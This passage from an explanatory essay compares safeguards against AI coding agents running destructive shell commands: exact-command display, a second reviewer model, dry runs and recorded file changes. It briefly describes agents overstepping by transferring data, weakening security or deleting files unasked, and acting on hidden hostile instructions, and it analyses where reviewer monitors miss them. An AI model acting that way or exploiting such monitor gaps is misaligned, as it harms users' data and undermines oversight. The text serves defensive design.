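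The value of *d* varies from reader to reader. Someone who knows the order in which `find` processes its arguments will notice the misplaced `-delete` and hardly needs the description. A beginner needs it much more but is less likely to notice that it's wrong.

### What each remedy can correct

Remedies for misleading descriptions differ in which errors they can correct:

| Remedy | Errors it can correct | Errors it can leave |
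|---|---|---|
| Showing the exact command | Options that the description omits or misstates, if the reader knows them | Effects that depend on scripts or on the contents of folders |
| A second model | Slips, and misunderstandings that it doesn't share | Shared misunderstandings, and facts that neither model has |
| A dry run | Wrong beliefs about what an option does or which files it affects | Effects that the dry run doesn't imitate |
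| Recorded effects | Wrong predictions about any change that the software tracks | Changes it doesn't track, and data already sent elsewhere |

#### The exact command

Showing the command takes almost no effort, and it would reveal the `--delete` option that a description of an rsync command might omit. This helps only if the reader knows what the option does.

Even the exact text of a command isn't always what the computer runs. Before a shell starts a program, it replaces an unquoted `*` with the names of matching files. If one of those files is called `-delete`, the program may treat the name as an instruction. For this reason, although Claude Code can normally run `find` without approval when it only searches, in Manual mode it needs the user's approval if the command contains an unquoted `*`. It also needs approval for commands that the software can't fully parse, and for `find` commands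 that delete files, even if a general rule allows `find`. These checks use fixed rules, so they work even if the agent has misinterpreted its command.

#### A second model

In OpenAI's published tests on artificial cases, its reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have transferred data, weakened security or done something irreversible without being asked to. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile instructions hidden in what the agent had read, counting only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including other categories, such as destructive deletion, lowered that rate to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the misses were not serious enough to block. These figures measure decisions to allow or deny an action, so they don't show how well the reviewer would describe a command to a person.

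How much such a reviewer helps depends heavily on whether it fails in the same cases as the description. As an illustration, its 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions can be combined with the 14.7% miss rate for descriptions. If the two fail independently, about 1.4% of harmful commands will get past both, and the risk after a reassuring description and a favorable review is about 0.014%. If every command the reviewer misses also has a misleading description, 9.7% will get past both, and the risk is about 0.1%, roughly seven times as high even though each model is as accurate as before.

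OpenAI's reviewer isn't fully independent of the agent. OpenAI says the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the results of earlier commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Cunningham notes in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* that the record of the proposed action also includes the agent's justification. The reviewer needs much of this material to tell whether the user wanted the action, but it could also pass on the agent's mistaken belief about what a folder contains. The reviewer can inspect files to check such a belief but, according to OpenAI, rarely does.

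#### Dry runs and recorded effects

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. Rsync has an option for this, `--dry-run`. The `find` command has no such option, but replacing `-delete` with `-print` has a similar effect:

```bash
find build -print -name '*.tmp'
```

This lists every file in `build`, which would immediately show a person that the original command doesn't delete only temporary files. The replacement has to keep the rest of the command in the same order. If the agent wrote the preview from scratch, it might put `-print` at the end. The list would then contain only temporary files, even though the real command would still delete everything. Software that derives the preview from the command avoids this, but many commands and most scripts have no safe preview. The contents of a folder can also change between the preview and the real run.

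A file system like the one Zhong and colleagues built can record a command's changes and hold them back until the user accepts them, so no one has to predict the effects. In the `find` example, the user would see a list of every deleted file and could reject the deletions, whatever the agent had believed about the order.

If a command's list of deletions is too long to read, the user will probably want a summary, and a model's summary can leave out the one deletion that matters.
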